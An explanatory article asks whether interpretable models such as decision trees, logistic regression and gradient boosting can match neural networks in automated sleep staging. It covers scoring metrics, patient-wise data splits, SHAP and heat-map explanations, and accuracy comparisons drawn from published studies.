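# Can interpretable models match neural networks in clinical prediction? The case of automated sleep staging

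## What is sleep staging, and how are models for it scored?

Sleep staging means sorting a night's sleep into five stages: wakefulness (Wake), rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, and three stages of non-REM sleep, from light to deep (N1, N2 and N3). Doctors use it to diagnose disorders such as insomnia, narcolepsy and sleep apnea. A trained technician usually does the staging by eye, but computer programs can also do it. Some of these programs are interpretable models, meaning that a person can follow the model's own calculation from input to output. Others are black-box models, usually neural networks, whose calculations are too large or complex for anyone to follow. Researchers have run both kinds on the same recordings, so sleep staging is a good case for testing how much performance, if any, a hospital loses by choosing an interpretable model.

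### What the technician looks for

The overnight recording is called polysomnography (PSG). *Technical notes for digital polysomnography recording in sleep medicine practice* (Tripathi, 2008) describes the standard set-up. Electrodes at the front, middle and back of the scalp record brain waves (the electroencephalogram, EEG). An electrode near the outer corner of each eye tracks eye movements (EOG), and electrodes on the chin measure muscle tone (EMG). Other sensors record leg movements, breathing, blood oxygen, body position and heart activity. Doctors need these to detect apnea or abnormal leg movements, but sleep staging relies on the EEG, EOG and chin EMG.

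The technician divides the night into 30-second pieces called epochs and gives each epoch one stage, following the manual of the American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM). Before that manual came out in 2007, laboratories used a 1968 manual by Allan Rechtschaffen and Anthony Kales, which split deep sleep into two stages. Some public datasets still use the old labels, so researchers merge the two deep stages into one, N3, before training a model on the data.

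A relaxed person with closed eyes produces alpha waves, at 8 to 13 cycles per second (hertz, Hz), at the back of the head. The current manual calls this the "posterior dominant rhythm", according to AASM's *Summary of Updates in Version 3* (2023). When alpha fills more than half of an epoch, scorers label the epoch Wake. As the person drifts off into N1, weaker, mixed waves, mostly of 4 to 7 Hz, replace alpha, and the eyes begin to roll slowly.

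N2 starts with a sleep spindle, which is a burst of 11 to 16 Hz waves, or a K-complex, which is a sharp negative wave followed immediately by a positive one. Either must last at least half a second. An epoch is scored as N3 if slow waves, which have a frequency of 0.5 to 2 Hz and an amplitude of more than 75 microvolts, take up at least 20% of it, or six seconds out of thirty. In REM sleep the EEG has low amplitude and mixed frequencies, much as in N1, so the technician relies on the other channels, which show quick, irregular eye movements and chin muscle tone that is usually at its lowest of the night.

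Some scoring rules depend on neighboring epochs. Once N2 has begun, an epoch with no spindle or K-complex still counts as N2 until something ends that stage, such as an awakening or a shift into N3. REM sleep likewise continues through epochs without eye movements, as long as chin muscle tone stays low and the EEG stays low in amplitude, without spindles or K-complexes. A model that receives one epoch at a time lacks the information to apply these rules.

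An eight-hour recording has 960 epochs, and a scorer must judge each one. *An open-source, high-performance tool for automated sleep staging* (Vallat and Walker, 2021) gives a time of up to two hours for a well-trained scorer, or at most seven and a half seconds per epoch. *YASA automated sleep staging performance across seven nights of normal sleep* (Chen, Pruett and Scullin, 2026) gives two to three hours. Two experienced scorers still agree on only about 83% of epochs.

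### Six ways to label one epoch

An epoch from the middle of the night might contain slow waves for 9 of its 30 seconds, one spindle, and no eye movements.

A written rule handles this directly. Nine seconds is 30% of the epoch, which is more than 20%, so the label is N3. The other rules are harder to write down. Al-Hussaini, Xiao and colleagues (2019) complain in *SLEEPER* that most of the manual's rules are too vague for a computer. For instance, the manual illustrates "low amplitude mixed frequency" activity with pictures but gives no threshold for "low".

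A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no tests. An algorithm chooses the tests and their thresholds using epochs that people have already labeled. The first test might be whether slow waves last more than 3 seconds, and the next whether they last more than 6. Our epoch passes both and falls in a group where most training epochs were N3, so the tree labels it N3. The thresholds may differ from the manual's because the algorithm chooses the ones that best separate the training epochs.

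The inputs to such a tree are hand-built features: numbers that a computer derives from the signal by a formula a person chose, such as the power in the delta band (the slowest waves). Logistic regression starts from the same kind of feature. It multiplies each feature *x* by a weight *w*, adds up the results together with a constant *b*, and does this once per stage. Then it turns the five totals *z* into probabilities:

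$$z_c = b_c + w_{c,1}x_1 + \dots + w_{c,n}x_n, \qquad p(c) = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Suppose our epoch's totals are 3 for N3, 2 for N2, 0 for both N1 and REM, and −1 for Wake. The formula gives N3 a probability of 67% and N2 a probability of 25%, so the label is N3. Van Der Donckt, Van Der Donckt and colleagues (2022) built a model of this type in *Do Not Sleep on Traditional Machine Learning*, with 1,048 features per epoch. They computed the same 131 features on eight stretches of the recording: the epoch itself, three longer windows of 60 or 90 seconds around it, the two epochs before it and the two after.

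Gradient boosting adds up hundreds or thousands of small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. For our epoch, an early tree might raise the total for N3 because of the slow waves, and a later one might lower it a little because of the spindle. Vallat and Walker's program, YASA, runs 500 rounds of boosting with trees at most five tests deep. Its features include averages over the surrounding seven and a half minutes. They also include the time since the start of the recording, because deep sleep comes mostly early in the night and REM sleep mostly late.

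A convolutional neural network (CNN) learns its features from the raw signal instead of using hand-built ones. The CNN in *SLEEPER* takes in 9 channels at 200 measurements per second, or 54,000 numbers per epoch. It slides short, learned patterns along the signal and computes how well each one matches at each point. The patterns in the first layer span about one second, and some could come to match slow waves. Three such layers reduce the epoch to 2,496 numbers, called its embedding. The last layer computes five weighted sums of these numbers and converts them into probabilities. This is the same step that logistic regression performs, except that the inputs are learned rather than hand-built.

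The sixth model adds a recurrent layer on top of the CNN. This layer processes the epochs in order and carries a running summary from each to the next, so N3 on either side of our epoch makes N3 more likely for it too. DeepSleepNet, a 2017 system that appears in many comparisons, does this in both directions along the night. The layer suits the manual's rules about continuing N2 and REM. Features can also supply context, and both Van Der Donckt and colleagues and Vallat and Walker use them to give it to simpler models.

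### What the scores measure

Researchers score a model by comparing its labels with a technician's and counting how often each pair of labels occurs in a grid called a confusion matrix. Here is one for an invented night of 960 epochs, with the technician's labels in the rows and the model's in the columns.

| Technician | Wake | N1 | N2 | N3 | REM | Total | Sensitivity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
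| Wake | 92 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 100 | 92.0% | 0.88 |
| N1 | 12 | 3 | 30 | 0 | 15 | 60 | 5.0% | 0.09 |
| N2 | 4 | 2 | 420 | 14 | 10 | 450 | 93.3% | 0.90 |
| N3 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 135 | 0 | 150 | 90.0% | 0.90 |
| REM | 2 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 185 | 200 | 92.5% | 0.90 |
| Model's total | 110 | 6 | 482 | 149 | 213 | 960 | | |

Accuracy is the share of all epochs that the model got right: 835 of 960, or 87.0%. Sensitivity belongs to one stage and is the share of that stage's epochs that the model found. For N1 it is 3 of 60. Precision runs the other way: of the 6 epochs that the model labeled N1, 3 really were, so precision is 50%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two,

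$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{sensitivity}}{\text{precision} + \text{sensitivity}},$$

and it stays low if either is low. Macro F1 is the plain average of the five F1 scores, here 0.73.

So a model can be right on 87% of epochs and almost never find N1. With only 60 epochs, N1 can change accuracy by at most about six points, but its F1 score counts for a fifth of macro F1. If this model had found every N1 epoch and changed nothing else, accuracy would have risen from 87.0% to 92.9%, and macro F1 from 0.73 to 0.93.

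Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that two sets of labels would reach by chance. For each stage, multiply the technician's share of epochs by the model's share, then add the five products. The sum, *p*<sub>e</sub>, is 0.318 here, and kappa is

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.870 - 0.318}{1 - 0.318} = 0.81.$$

That is on the border between "substantial" and "almost perfect" agreement under the convention that Al-Hussaini and colleagues follow. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance, but it shows the missing N1 only slightly better than accuracy does.

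A real result is more extreme than the invented night. In *Personalized Scorer Modeling*, Hoseini, Baseri and colleagues (2026) trained a random forest (a large set of trees that vote) on recordings from 55 people with sleep apnea. Measured against one scorer's labels, it reached 83.66% accuracy but an F1 for N1 of 0.12%, on a scale that runs to 100%. The paper gives this model an overall F1 of 82.14%, but the plain average of its five stage scores is 65.9%, so "overall F1" cannot mean macro F1.

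Training can partly counteract this. Vallat and Walker trained YASA with a weight of 2.2 on each N1 epoch, against 1 for N2, because an unweighted model would rarely choose a stage that fills about 5% of the night. YASA still missed most N1 epochs when Chen and colleagues ran it on 483 nights from healthy young adults. Its average agreement with their technician was 82.9%, but it found only 4,442 of 10,722 N1 epochs and labeled 11,672 epochs from other stages as N1. Their counts give a macro F1 of about 0.74.

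The last common measure, ROC-AUC, scores the probabilities a model assigns to each stage. The ROC-AUC for N3 is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen N3 epoch a higher probability of N3 than a randomly chosen epoch of any other stage. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. With five stages, researchers usually average the five values. A model that ranks well can still make bad decisions at a particular cut-off. *Patient-wise evaluation of sleep-disorder classifiers on the CAP Sleep Database* (Ifat, Mridul and Bhuiyan, 2026) used logistic regression to separate healthy people from people with a sleep disorder and reported an AUC of 0.800, but at the default cut-off the model correctly identified only about 4 of the 15 healthy people.

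These scales are easy to mix up. On one set of hospital recordings, the CNN in *SLEEPER* had an accuracy of 81.6%, a ROC-AUC of 87.4% and a kappa of 0.742. Models reported at 87% in one paper and 82% in another may therefore be equally good if the papers use different metrics.

### Which patients the test uses

These scores mean little if the model was trained on other parts of the night it is tested on. EEG recordings differ between people and between sets of electrodes. If a researcher shuffles all epochs together before splitting them, epochs from each person end up in both the training and the test data, and the model can score higher by recognizing the person.

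*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) works through an example with EEG-like data for 30 people, with 20 epochs each and a yes-or-no label to predict. With shuffled epochs, the model made 18 errors in 600 (97.0% accuracy). When each person in turn was held out of training, it made 174 errors (71.0% accuracy). Ifat and colleagues found a similar drop in published work when they rebuilt four programs that diagnose sleep disorders and changed only how the data were split. Balanced accuracy (sensitivity averaged over the classes) fell from between 0.680 and 0.991 to between 0.177 and 0.415, while guessing among the five classes would give 0.2.

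The danger is probably smaller for staging than those collapses suggest. A diagnosis stays the same all night, so a model can get it right by recognizing the person, whereas the sleep stage keeps changing. Some leakage remains, though. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) points out that stretches of EEG close in time share slow drifts, electrode contact and background brain state. Features that span 90 seconds also overlap with those of the next epoch. There is less direct evidence on staging. *End-to-end Sleep Staging with Raw Single Channel EEG using Deep Residual ConvNets* (2019) reports that an earlier method scored 8.8% lower in a re-run than in its original paper. It suggests two causes, a larger number of epochs and a split by patient, but how much each contributed is unknown.

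Keeping all of a patient's data on one side of the split prevents this leakage. Van Der Donckt and colleagues do this in their cross-validation, testing on each group of patients in turn and training on the rest. Most people in one of their datasets were recorded for two nights, and both nights have to stay in the same group. Hoseini and colleagues list subject-independent validation as future work, so their 83.66% may overstate the random forest's performance. Leakage doesn't explain the model's failure on N1, since it would have made N1 easier to detect.

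When data are split by patient, the test patients still come from the same hospitals as the training patients, with the same equipment and often the same technicians. Testing on such a split is called an internal test, while an external test uses recordings from a source that supplied no training data. Vallat and Walker ran both. Their internal test had 585 nights from six of the seven collections that YASA trained on, and their external test had 75 nights from a separate collection, in which five technicians had scored every night. Van Der Donckt and colleagues use "direct transfer" to mean training on one dataset and testing on another, but their own direct-transfer test was internal, because the 58 training patients and the 20 test patients came from the same study.

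How a readable model compares with others therefore depends on the measure as well as on how the models are tested. On those same 20 people, with identical features and patient-wise cross-validation, logistic regression had a higher macro F1 than gradient boosting (0.809 versus 0.802) but lower accuracy (0.857 versus 0.864). A claim that a readable model is "as good" as a neural network needs to specify the measure and the patients.

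## Which of these models can a person read?

Anyone who claims that a readable model is "as good" as a neural network also needs to specify what "readable" means. Researchers use "readable", and the more technical "interpretable", to mean several different things, which *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes.

A model is simulatable, in Lipton's terms, if a person can take an epoch's inputs and the model's parameters and work through every calculation to the label in reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning, even if there are too many to work through. A post-hoc explanation is an account of the output that a separate method produces afterwards, while the model itself stays as opaque as before. Lipton also lists algorithmic transparency, which concerns the training procedure, such as whether it provably settles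 on a single solution. That matters to engineers, but it doesn't help a clinician understand why a particular epoch was labelled N2.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats these levels as nested, so that any model a person can simulate is also one whose parts make sense. But in sleep staging, a person can work through a tree of four tests on obscure statistics by hand without knowing what any of the tests means.

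Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, defines an interpretable model more loosely, as one "constrained in model form" so that it is useful to someone or respects what is known about the field. For example, the output may only be allowed to rise as a certain input rises. Rudin thinks interpretability is a spectrum and can have no single definition, but offers a rule of thumb for tabular data, which is that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two. Rudin also counts a model as a black box if its owner keeps it secret, however simple it is. YASA's code is public, but the model may still be too large for a person to read.

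### Counting the steps

A tree of depth 4 makes at most four tests on any epoch and has at most 15 tests and 16 endpoints in total. That is more than Rudin's seven to nine items, but it still fits on a page. Each extra level doubles the number of endpoints but adds only one test to the path, so a tree can become too large for a page while each decision stays easy to follow. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) caps the depth of its trees to keep them simulatable. Al-Hussaini and colleagues drew a tree of depth 5 to show how to read SLEEPER, but the stage-by-stage scores they reported came from a tree of depth 9, which can have 511 tests. The smaller tree had a ROC-AUC of 81%, compared with more than 84% for the larger.

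The logistic regression that Van Der Donckt and colleagues built has 1,048 features and five stages, so it has 5,240 weights plus five constants, too many for a person to work through by hand. But each weighted feature adds a definite amount to a stage's total, so software can list the ten largest contributions to a decision, and these are exact parts of the calculation. The pipeline first converts every feature to roughly its rank among the training values, so the weights apply to ranks rather than to microvolts or hertz. Each weight also has to be interpreted alongside the others. Lipton gives the example of a flu risk model in which the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age. The sleep features overlap heavily because the same 131 numbers recur in eight windows. Delta power in the current epoch could therefore get a negative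 weight for N3 because delta power over 90 seconds has a large positive one.

Gradient boosting models are harder to read. Vallat and Walker trained YASA with the LightGBM library, which builds one tree per class in every round, according to LightGBM's *Parameters*. With 500 rounds and five sleep stages, that makes 2,500 trees. Each tree applies up to five tests, so staging one epoch can require 12,500 tests and then adding 2,500 numbers. At one test per second, a person would need about three and a half hours for the tests alone, whereas a technician stages an epoch in seven and a half seconds.

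Keeping each tree small doesn't make a boosted model much easier to read. A tree from round 300 corrects the errors left by the previous 299 rounds, so it has no clinical meaning by itself. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) makes the general point that a person can't work out a decision by thought alone when a model has a very large number of simple rules.

Even so, papers on sleep staging often call boosting interpretable. Al-Hussaini and colleagues count it as an interpretable classifier, along with the single tree and logistic regression. *SERF* (Al-Hussaini and Mitchell, 2022), a successor to SLEEPER, presents boosted trees as one version of an interpretable method. Vallat and Walker say they can explain YASA's features in lay terms, and for that reason contrast it with "a black-box algorithm". Van Der Donckt and colleagues are more careful and concede that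 classical models are "not fully white-box". Rudin groups boosted trees with deep neural networks as complex classifiers.

Rudin's grouping fits better. If an interpretable model is one whose calculation a person can follow from input to output, gradient boosting isn't interpretable. The argument for calling it interpretable is that its inputs have names, but naming the inputs doesn't make 12,500 tests easier to follow.

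### What a name is worth

Named inputs still help a person read a model, but how much depends on what they name. Slow-wave duration is among the easiest to interpret. It is measured in seconds, the AASM manual sets a threshold for it (six seconds out of thirty), and a clinician who doubts the computer's figure can measure it on the trace.

Binned Fourier entropy is another matter. tsfresh's *Overview on extracted features*, the documentation of the library it comes from, defines it as the binned entropy of the signal's power spectral density. To compute it, a program estimates the signal's power at many frequencies, sorts those power values into bins of equal width, and applies the entropy formula to the share *p* of values in each bin:

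$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Binned Fourier entropy depends on how many frequencies fall in each power bin and ignores which frequencies they are. With two bins and 100 frequencies, of which five have high power and 95 have low power, the entropy is −(0.95 ln 0.95 + 0.05 ln 0.05), or about 0.20. It is the same whether the five strong frequencies are slow waves, in which case the epoch may be deep sleep, or alpha waves, in which case the person may be awake with closed eyes. A model can make good use of this feature in combination with others, but a clinician who reads "binned Fourier entropy = 0.20" learns very little. Van Der Donckt and colleagues compute it with seven numbers of bins, on four signals and in eight windows, so it accounts for 224 of their 1,048 features.

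YASA has the same difficulty to a lesser degree. Its most important feature is the total power of the eye channel, which is easy to explain, but the next is the fractal dimension of the EEG, a measure of how jagged the trace is. Vallat and Walker wanted YASA to work with many different electrode set-ups, so they left out the features a clinician would recognize most easily, those that depend on detecting specific events such as slow waves. Lipton had described this trade-off more generally, noting that linear models often need heavily engineered features to perform as well as deep networks, and then lose decomposability.

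A familiar feature name can also mislead readers. One test in Al-Hussaini and Mitchell's depth-4 tree is "Slow Waves ≥ 0.01". "Slow Waves" here is a score that their method derives from a neural network's embedding, not a duration or an amplitude, and a clinician cannot measure it on the trace.

### How SHAP explains a decision

When a model's calculation is too long to read, researchers usually turn to a post-hoc method. For models with named inputs, the common choice is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017. It splits a model's output among the inputs, using a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among players.

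Suppose a model estimates the probability of N3 from two inputs, slow-wave duration and the number of spindles. It gives a 60% probability of N3 to an epoch with nine seconds of slow waves and one spindle. To explain that prediction, SHAP compares the epoch with a background epoch, here one with no slow waves or spindles, for which the model gives 20%. SHAP also runs the model on the two mixtures of these epochs. The model gives 80% for the slow waves without the spindle and 14% for the spindle without the slow waves.

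We can turn the background epoch into the real one by changing one input at a time. The two inputs can change in either order, and SHAP averages the resulting changes in the model's output over both orders.

| Order of changes | Effect of slow waves | Effect of spindle |
|---|---|---|
| Slow waves first | +60 (20% to 80%) | −20 (80% to 60%) |
| Spindle first | +46 (14% to 60%) | −6 (20% to 14%) |
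| Average (SHAP value) | +53 | −13 |

The SHAP values always add up to the difference between the two outputs: 20 + 53 − 13 = 60. In practice, SHAP averages over many background epochs. With 1,048 features there are 2<sup>1048</sup> possible mixtures, so software has to sample them or use the model's structure.

SHAP shows which inputs pushed a decision up or down, and roughly how far. But when Al-Hussaini and Mitchell applied it to their boosted trees, they could tie only two of the seven most important features to specific signs in the manual. Those were spindles, which ranked third, and slow waves, the defining sign of N3, which ranked seventh. The other five were general properties of the signal.

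SHAP doesn't show how the model calculates its prediction. A clinician can't tell from the values +53 and −13 whether the model's threshold for slow waves is three seconds or six. The clinician also can't see that the spindle mattered much more when slow waves were present (20 points) than when they were absent (6 points). A different model, in which slow waves always add 53 points and a spindle always subtracts 13, would get the same SHAP values for this epoch, but it would give 73% instead of 80% to an epoch with slow waves and no spindle.

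When features overlap, a mixture might also combine values that would never occur together in a real recording, such as high delta power in the current epoch and low delta power in a longer window that contains it. The explanation then depends partly on how the model treats impossible data. Rudin suggests calling the output of such methods "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, which seems right for SHAP.

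### Heat maps for neural networks

A CNN takes in raw signal, so it has no named features to which a prediction can be attributed. Post-hoc methods for CNNs instead produce a heat map that scores each moment of the epoch. In *Transparency in Sleep Staging* (2023), Sharma, Maiti and colleagues adapted Grad-CAM, a method from image recognition. It weights each pattern detector in a late layer by how strongly the stage's score depends on it, then adds up their weighted responses at each point in the epoch. Sharma and colleagues reported that the maps corresponded closely to sleep experts' annotations in a blind test.

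Different methods give different maps for the same network, though. Sandhu, Koenig and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Explainable Sleep Stage Classification using Single-Channel Electroencephalogram*, compared five of them on a CNN that reads one EEG channel. Besides Grad-CAM, they tested these four:

- Saliency measures how much the stage's score would change if one measurement moved slightly.
- Integrated Gradients starts from a flat signal, moves to the real one in 50 steps, averages that sensitivity along the way and multiplies it by the measurement.
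- DeepLIFT, in the version they used, does the same with only the two end points.
- Their variant of SHAP replaces the flat signal with 20 other epochs from the same person.

To score the maps, they filtered each epoch to the frequency band that the manual associates with its stage, such as delta for N3 or 12 to 15 Hz for N2. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the heat map and the strength of that band over the epoch's 3,000 measurements. It is 1 if the two rank every moment in the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated. These are the averages for 20 healthy adults from the public Sleep-EDF collection:

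| Method | Wake | N1 | N2 | N3 | REM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.092 | 0.118 | 0.204 | 0.290 | 0.199 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.045 | 0.075 | 0.138 | 0.121 | 0.139 |
| SHAP | 0.027 | 0.042 | 0.091 | 0.230 | 0.084 |
| Saliency | 0.035 | 0.068 | 0.131 | 0.005 | 0.121 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.002 |

Integrated Gradients ranked first on every sleep stage. It also had the highest average in all four groups of a second dataset of 100 patients, divided by sleep apnea severity. The paper's text ranks SHAP second, but on Sleep-EDF, DeepLIFT beat SHAP on four of the five stages. The best correlation was 0.29, which is still weak.

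Sandhu and colleagues call their measure "attribution fidelity", but it compares the heat map with the manual, whereas fidelity should mean that an explanation matches what the model computes. If the network had learned to detect N3 from an electrical artifact, a map that correctly highlighted the artifact would score badly, while a map that marked large delta waves would score well whatever the network did. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and SHAP all multiply by the size of the signal, and the measure is also based on signal size, so some of their lead may come from this overlap, as Sandhu and colleagues acknowledge. Grad-CAM has a separate disadvantage because its map has only 718 points, stretched to cover 3,000. It would help to scramble the network's weights and see whether the maps change, but Sandhu and colleagues leave that test to future work.

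Even a faithful heat map would show only where the evidence is. Rudin describes an image classifier whose maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. In sleep staging, a map could highlight the same nine seconds of slow waves whether the network chose N2 or N3, and the clinician would still not know why it chose one over the other.

### From readable to opaque

How easily a person can read a model depends on its size and inputs as well as its type. A logistic regression with seven clinical features would be among the easiest to read, and Lipton notes that a deep enough decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. The models that researchers have tested on sleep rank roughly as follows.

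| Grade | Model | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Readable as a whole | Written rules, or a tree about four or five levels deep, on features such as slow-wave duration | Follow the full calculation and check each input against the recording |
| Readable in parts | Logistic regression on 1,048 features | See the exact contribution of each input, though many inputs mean little to a clinician |
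| Named inputs only | Gradient boosting on hand-built features | Know what went in, and rely on SHAP for a summary of the rest |
| Readable last step | Small tree on scores from a neural network | Follow the final few tests, but not the origin of the numbers they use |
| Post-hoc only | CNN, with or without a recurrent layer | Look at a heat map |

People could disagree about whether gradient boosting or the small tree built on a neural network is easier to read. The tree itself is much easier to inspect, but its inputs come from the network it was supposed to make readable. A person can recompute every input to the boosted model from a published formula.

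## How accurate are trees and linear models that use only hand-built features?

A model given only hand-built features can't use anything in the recording that those features miss. The scoring manual is the natural source of features because clinicians already know its terms and can check them on the trace.

### The manual as yes-or-no questions

Al-Hussaini and colleagues tested models that use only hand-built features as a baseline for SLEEPER, which puts a small tree on top of a neural network. They turned the signs in the manual, along with suggestions from sleep experts, into 240 yes-or-no features of each epoch. Twelve show whether spindles fill more than 3, 6, 12 or 18 seconds of the epoch at the front, middle and back of the head. Twelve more do the same for slow waves. The other 216 show whether a channel's power in one of four frequency bands, its amplitude or its kurtosis (a measure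 of how extreme its outliers are) falls below the 20th, 40th, 60th or 80th percentile of the training data, for each of nine channels. The researchers then used a statistical test to choose the 96 features that differed most between stages.

The recordings came from two collections. ISRUC is a public dataset of 100 people aged 20 to 85, all with evidence of a sleep disorder, from a university hospital in Coimbra, Portugal. The other covers 2,000 people aged 42 to 64 from Massachusetts General Hospital (MGH). In each collection, 90% of the people were used for training and the rest for testing, which left only ten test patients in ISRUC.

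| Model | ISRUC accuracy | ISRUC kappa | MGH accuracy | MGH kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree on 96 questions | 67.1% | 0.564 | 66.1% | 0.510 |
| Logistic regression on 96 questions | 69.1% | 0.593 | 65.3% | 0.498 |
| Gradient boosting on 96 questions | 69.3% | 0.594 | 65.8% | 0.508 |
| CNN on the raw signal | 82.4% | 0.772 | 81.6% | 0.742 |

The tree's accuracy was about 15 percentage points lower than the CNN's on both collections, which amounts to nearly 150 extra errors over a night of 960 epochs. On the ISRUC test epochs, the CNN came close to the 83.0% agreement between two technicians, while the tree fell well short of it.

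The loss must have come mostly from turning the signal into 96 answers. The tree's simplicity wasn't the main cause, since boosting on the same answers gained two points on ISRUC and nothing on MGH. Lack of context wasn't either, because this CNN also receives one epoch at a time.

This is partly because the questions are coarse. An epoch whose alpha power is at the 41st percentile gives the same four answers as one at the 59th. In both collections, the selection step also removed every question about spindles or the chin muscle, which technicians use to recognize N2 and REM.

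Al-Hussaini and colleagues suggest that spindles also occur in other stages and that the chin signal is noisy. The wording of the questions may also contribute. They say a spindle lasts 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and under the manual a single one can be enough for N2, but their lowest threshold is 3 seconds. The answer to all twelve spindle questions is therefore "no" for an epoch with one clear spindle. For the chin, a technician looks for the lowest muscle tone of that person's night, whereas these questions compare each epoch with everyone in the training data. Someone with a weak chin signal could fall below the 20th percentile while wide awake. K-complexes had no separate question because experts agree too poorly on where they are (a kappa of 0.51).

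So 67% is the score of one rough translation of the manual, and a better translation could do better.

### From answers to measurements

Al-Hussaini and Mitchell tested models that use only hand-built features as baselines for SERF. They gave the models measured values, such as the alpha power at each electrode, instead of yes-or-no answers. They computed 87 features from the ISRUC dataset and kept 78. With these features, a decision tree reached 71.6% accuracy and gradient boosting reached 77.4%, compared with 84.0% for U-Time, a neural network that stages long stretches of the night at once.

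The comparison with the earlier baselines isn't exact, because the new feature set also included the mean, variance and skew of each channel. But the two tests seem to have been about equally hard, since SLEEPER's CNN scored 82.4% in the first paper and 82.5% in the second.

The single tree gained 4.5 points. With measured values, the training algorithm can put each cut-off wherever it best separates the stages, instead of only at one of four percentiles.

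Moving from one tree to many added another 5.8 points. Suppose the chance that a person is awake rises steadily with alpha power. A tree that tests alpha power once can only distinguish epochs above the cut-off from those below it. More tests would give finer groups, but a tree of depth 4 applies at most four tests to any epoch, and it needs some of them for slow waves and eye movements. In a boosted model, several small trees can each split alpha power at a different level, so that their sum approximates a smooth curve, while other trees use the other features. Boosting probably did so little for the SLEEPER baselines because their inputs are yes-or-no answers, which offer only a few fixed cut-offs.

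The remaining gap to the network is very uneven. These are the shares of each stage's epochs that the models found on ISRUC:

| Stage | Tree | Boosting | U-Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wake | 82.1% | 87.3% | 89.0% |
| N1 | 25.0% | 32.4% | 50.4% |
| N2 | 71.7% | 76.8% | 83.9% |
| N3 | 78.9% | 85.9% | 89.8% |
| REM | 74.9% | 78.8% | 95.1% |

Boosting was within four points of U-Time on Wake and N3, which the manual defines largely by how much of the epoch one kind of wave fills. It trailed by 16 points on REM and 18 on N1, which are hard to tell apart by EEG alone.

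Al-Hussaini and Mitchell repeated the test on Sleep-EDF, a public collection of 197 nights with two EEG channels, one eye channel and one chin channel. The tree reached 68.7%, boosting 81.0% and U-Time 86.2%. Boosting found more of the N3 epochs than U-Time (82.8% against 74.9%). They count 197 subjects, but the nights come from 100 people, nearly all of whom were recorded twice. If the split treated each night as a separate person, some people were in both the training and the test data. That would raise every model's score, though perhaps not equally.

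### What neighboring epochs add

None of the feature models described so far uses context from neighboring epochs. In *Rethinking Random Transformers as Adaptive Sequence Smoothers for Sleep Staging*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured how much this context improves a neural network's accuracy. They trained one network to stage single epochs, then added a transformer, a second network that blends each epoch's embedding with those of the epochs around it. On the first 20 people in Sleep-EDF, accuracy rose from 75.7% to 79.5%. On three other datasets, it rose by one to three percentage points.

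They also ran the transformer with its random starting weights, and it reached 80.0% on the same 20 people. On the other three sets, it either beat the trained transformer or came within half a point of it.

A network with random weights can't have learned which stage tends to follow which. It averages each epoch with others in the window, giving similar epochs more weight, so a stray N1 in a long run of N2 tends to disappear. Plain moving averages also helped over short windows, but over long ones they blurred real transitions and made accuracy worse than with no context.

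Smoothing doesn't explain all of the transformer's gain, though. When Liu and colleagues started from a weaker single-epoch network, which had learned its features without labels, the random transformer raised accuracy from 68.0% to 72.9%, and training raised it further to 77.3%. On recordings from the Sleep Heart Health Study, a large American cohort, the random transformer produced less than a third of the trained one's gain. The 20-person results are also imprecise, because an 80/10/10 split leaves only two people for testing.

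If much of the value of context comes from smoothing, hand-built features can provide it by covering more than 30 seconds.

### A linear model with 1,048 features

Van Der Donckt and colleagues designed their features this way. Their program takes two EEG channels, one eye channel and the chin channel. It filters the EEG and eye signals to 0.4 to 30 Hz, which covers the waves described in the manual, and the chin signal to 0.5 to 10 Hz. It has no step for removing artifacts.

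It then computes 131 features. A hundred of these are 25 statistics computed on each of the four signals. They describe the spread of the measurements, how often the signal crosses zero, how jagged or predictable it is, and the shape of its frequency spectrum. Another 21 give the total power of each EEG and eye signal and the share of that power in each of six frequency bands. The last ten combine bands on each EEG channel, for example by dividing delta power by beta power. None of the 131 features detects a spindle, a K-complex or a slow wave as an event. The closest feature to a spindle count is the share of power between 12 and 16 Hz.

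Computing the 131 features over eight stretches of the recording gives the full set of 1,048. The 60- and 90-second windows smooth the measurements, while separate measurements of the two epochs on either side let a model compare the current epoch with its neighbors. Using later epochs is fair because staging happens after the night is over, and a technician can look ahead too.

Van Der Donckt and colleagues fed these 1,048 features to two models, logistic regression and CatBoost (a gradient boosting program), and tuned neither. The logistic regression trains in under a minute on an old processor, not counting the time to compute the features. Staging a new night of sleep takes less than 25 seconds from start to finish.

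Three of their four datasets come from Sleep-EDF. SC-78 has 78 healthy people with an average age of 59, nearly all recorded for two nights, and SC-20 is the first 20 of them, who are young adults. ST has 22 people with mild difficulty falling asleep, who took the sleeping drug temazepam on one night and a placebo on the other. The fourth dataset, MASS SS3, has one night from each of 62 healthy people in the Montreal Archive of Sleep Studies. These are the macro F1 scores, with the chin signal included for the feature models:

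| Dataset | Logistic regression | Boosting | Best network trained on the same dataset | Best network with extra training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep-EDF SC-20 | 0.809 | 0.802 | 0.809 | 0.817 |
| Sleep-EDF ST | 0.792 | 0.795 | 0.786 | 0.810 |
| Sleep-EDF SC-78 | 0.771 | 0.775 | 0.787 | 0.788 |
| MASS SS3 | 0.807 | 0.817 | 0.847 | 0.840 |

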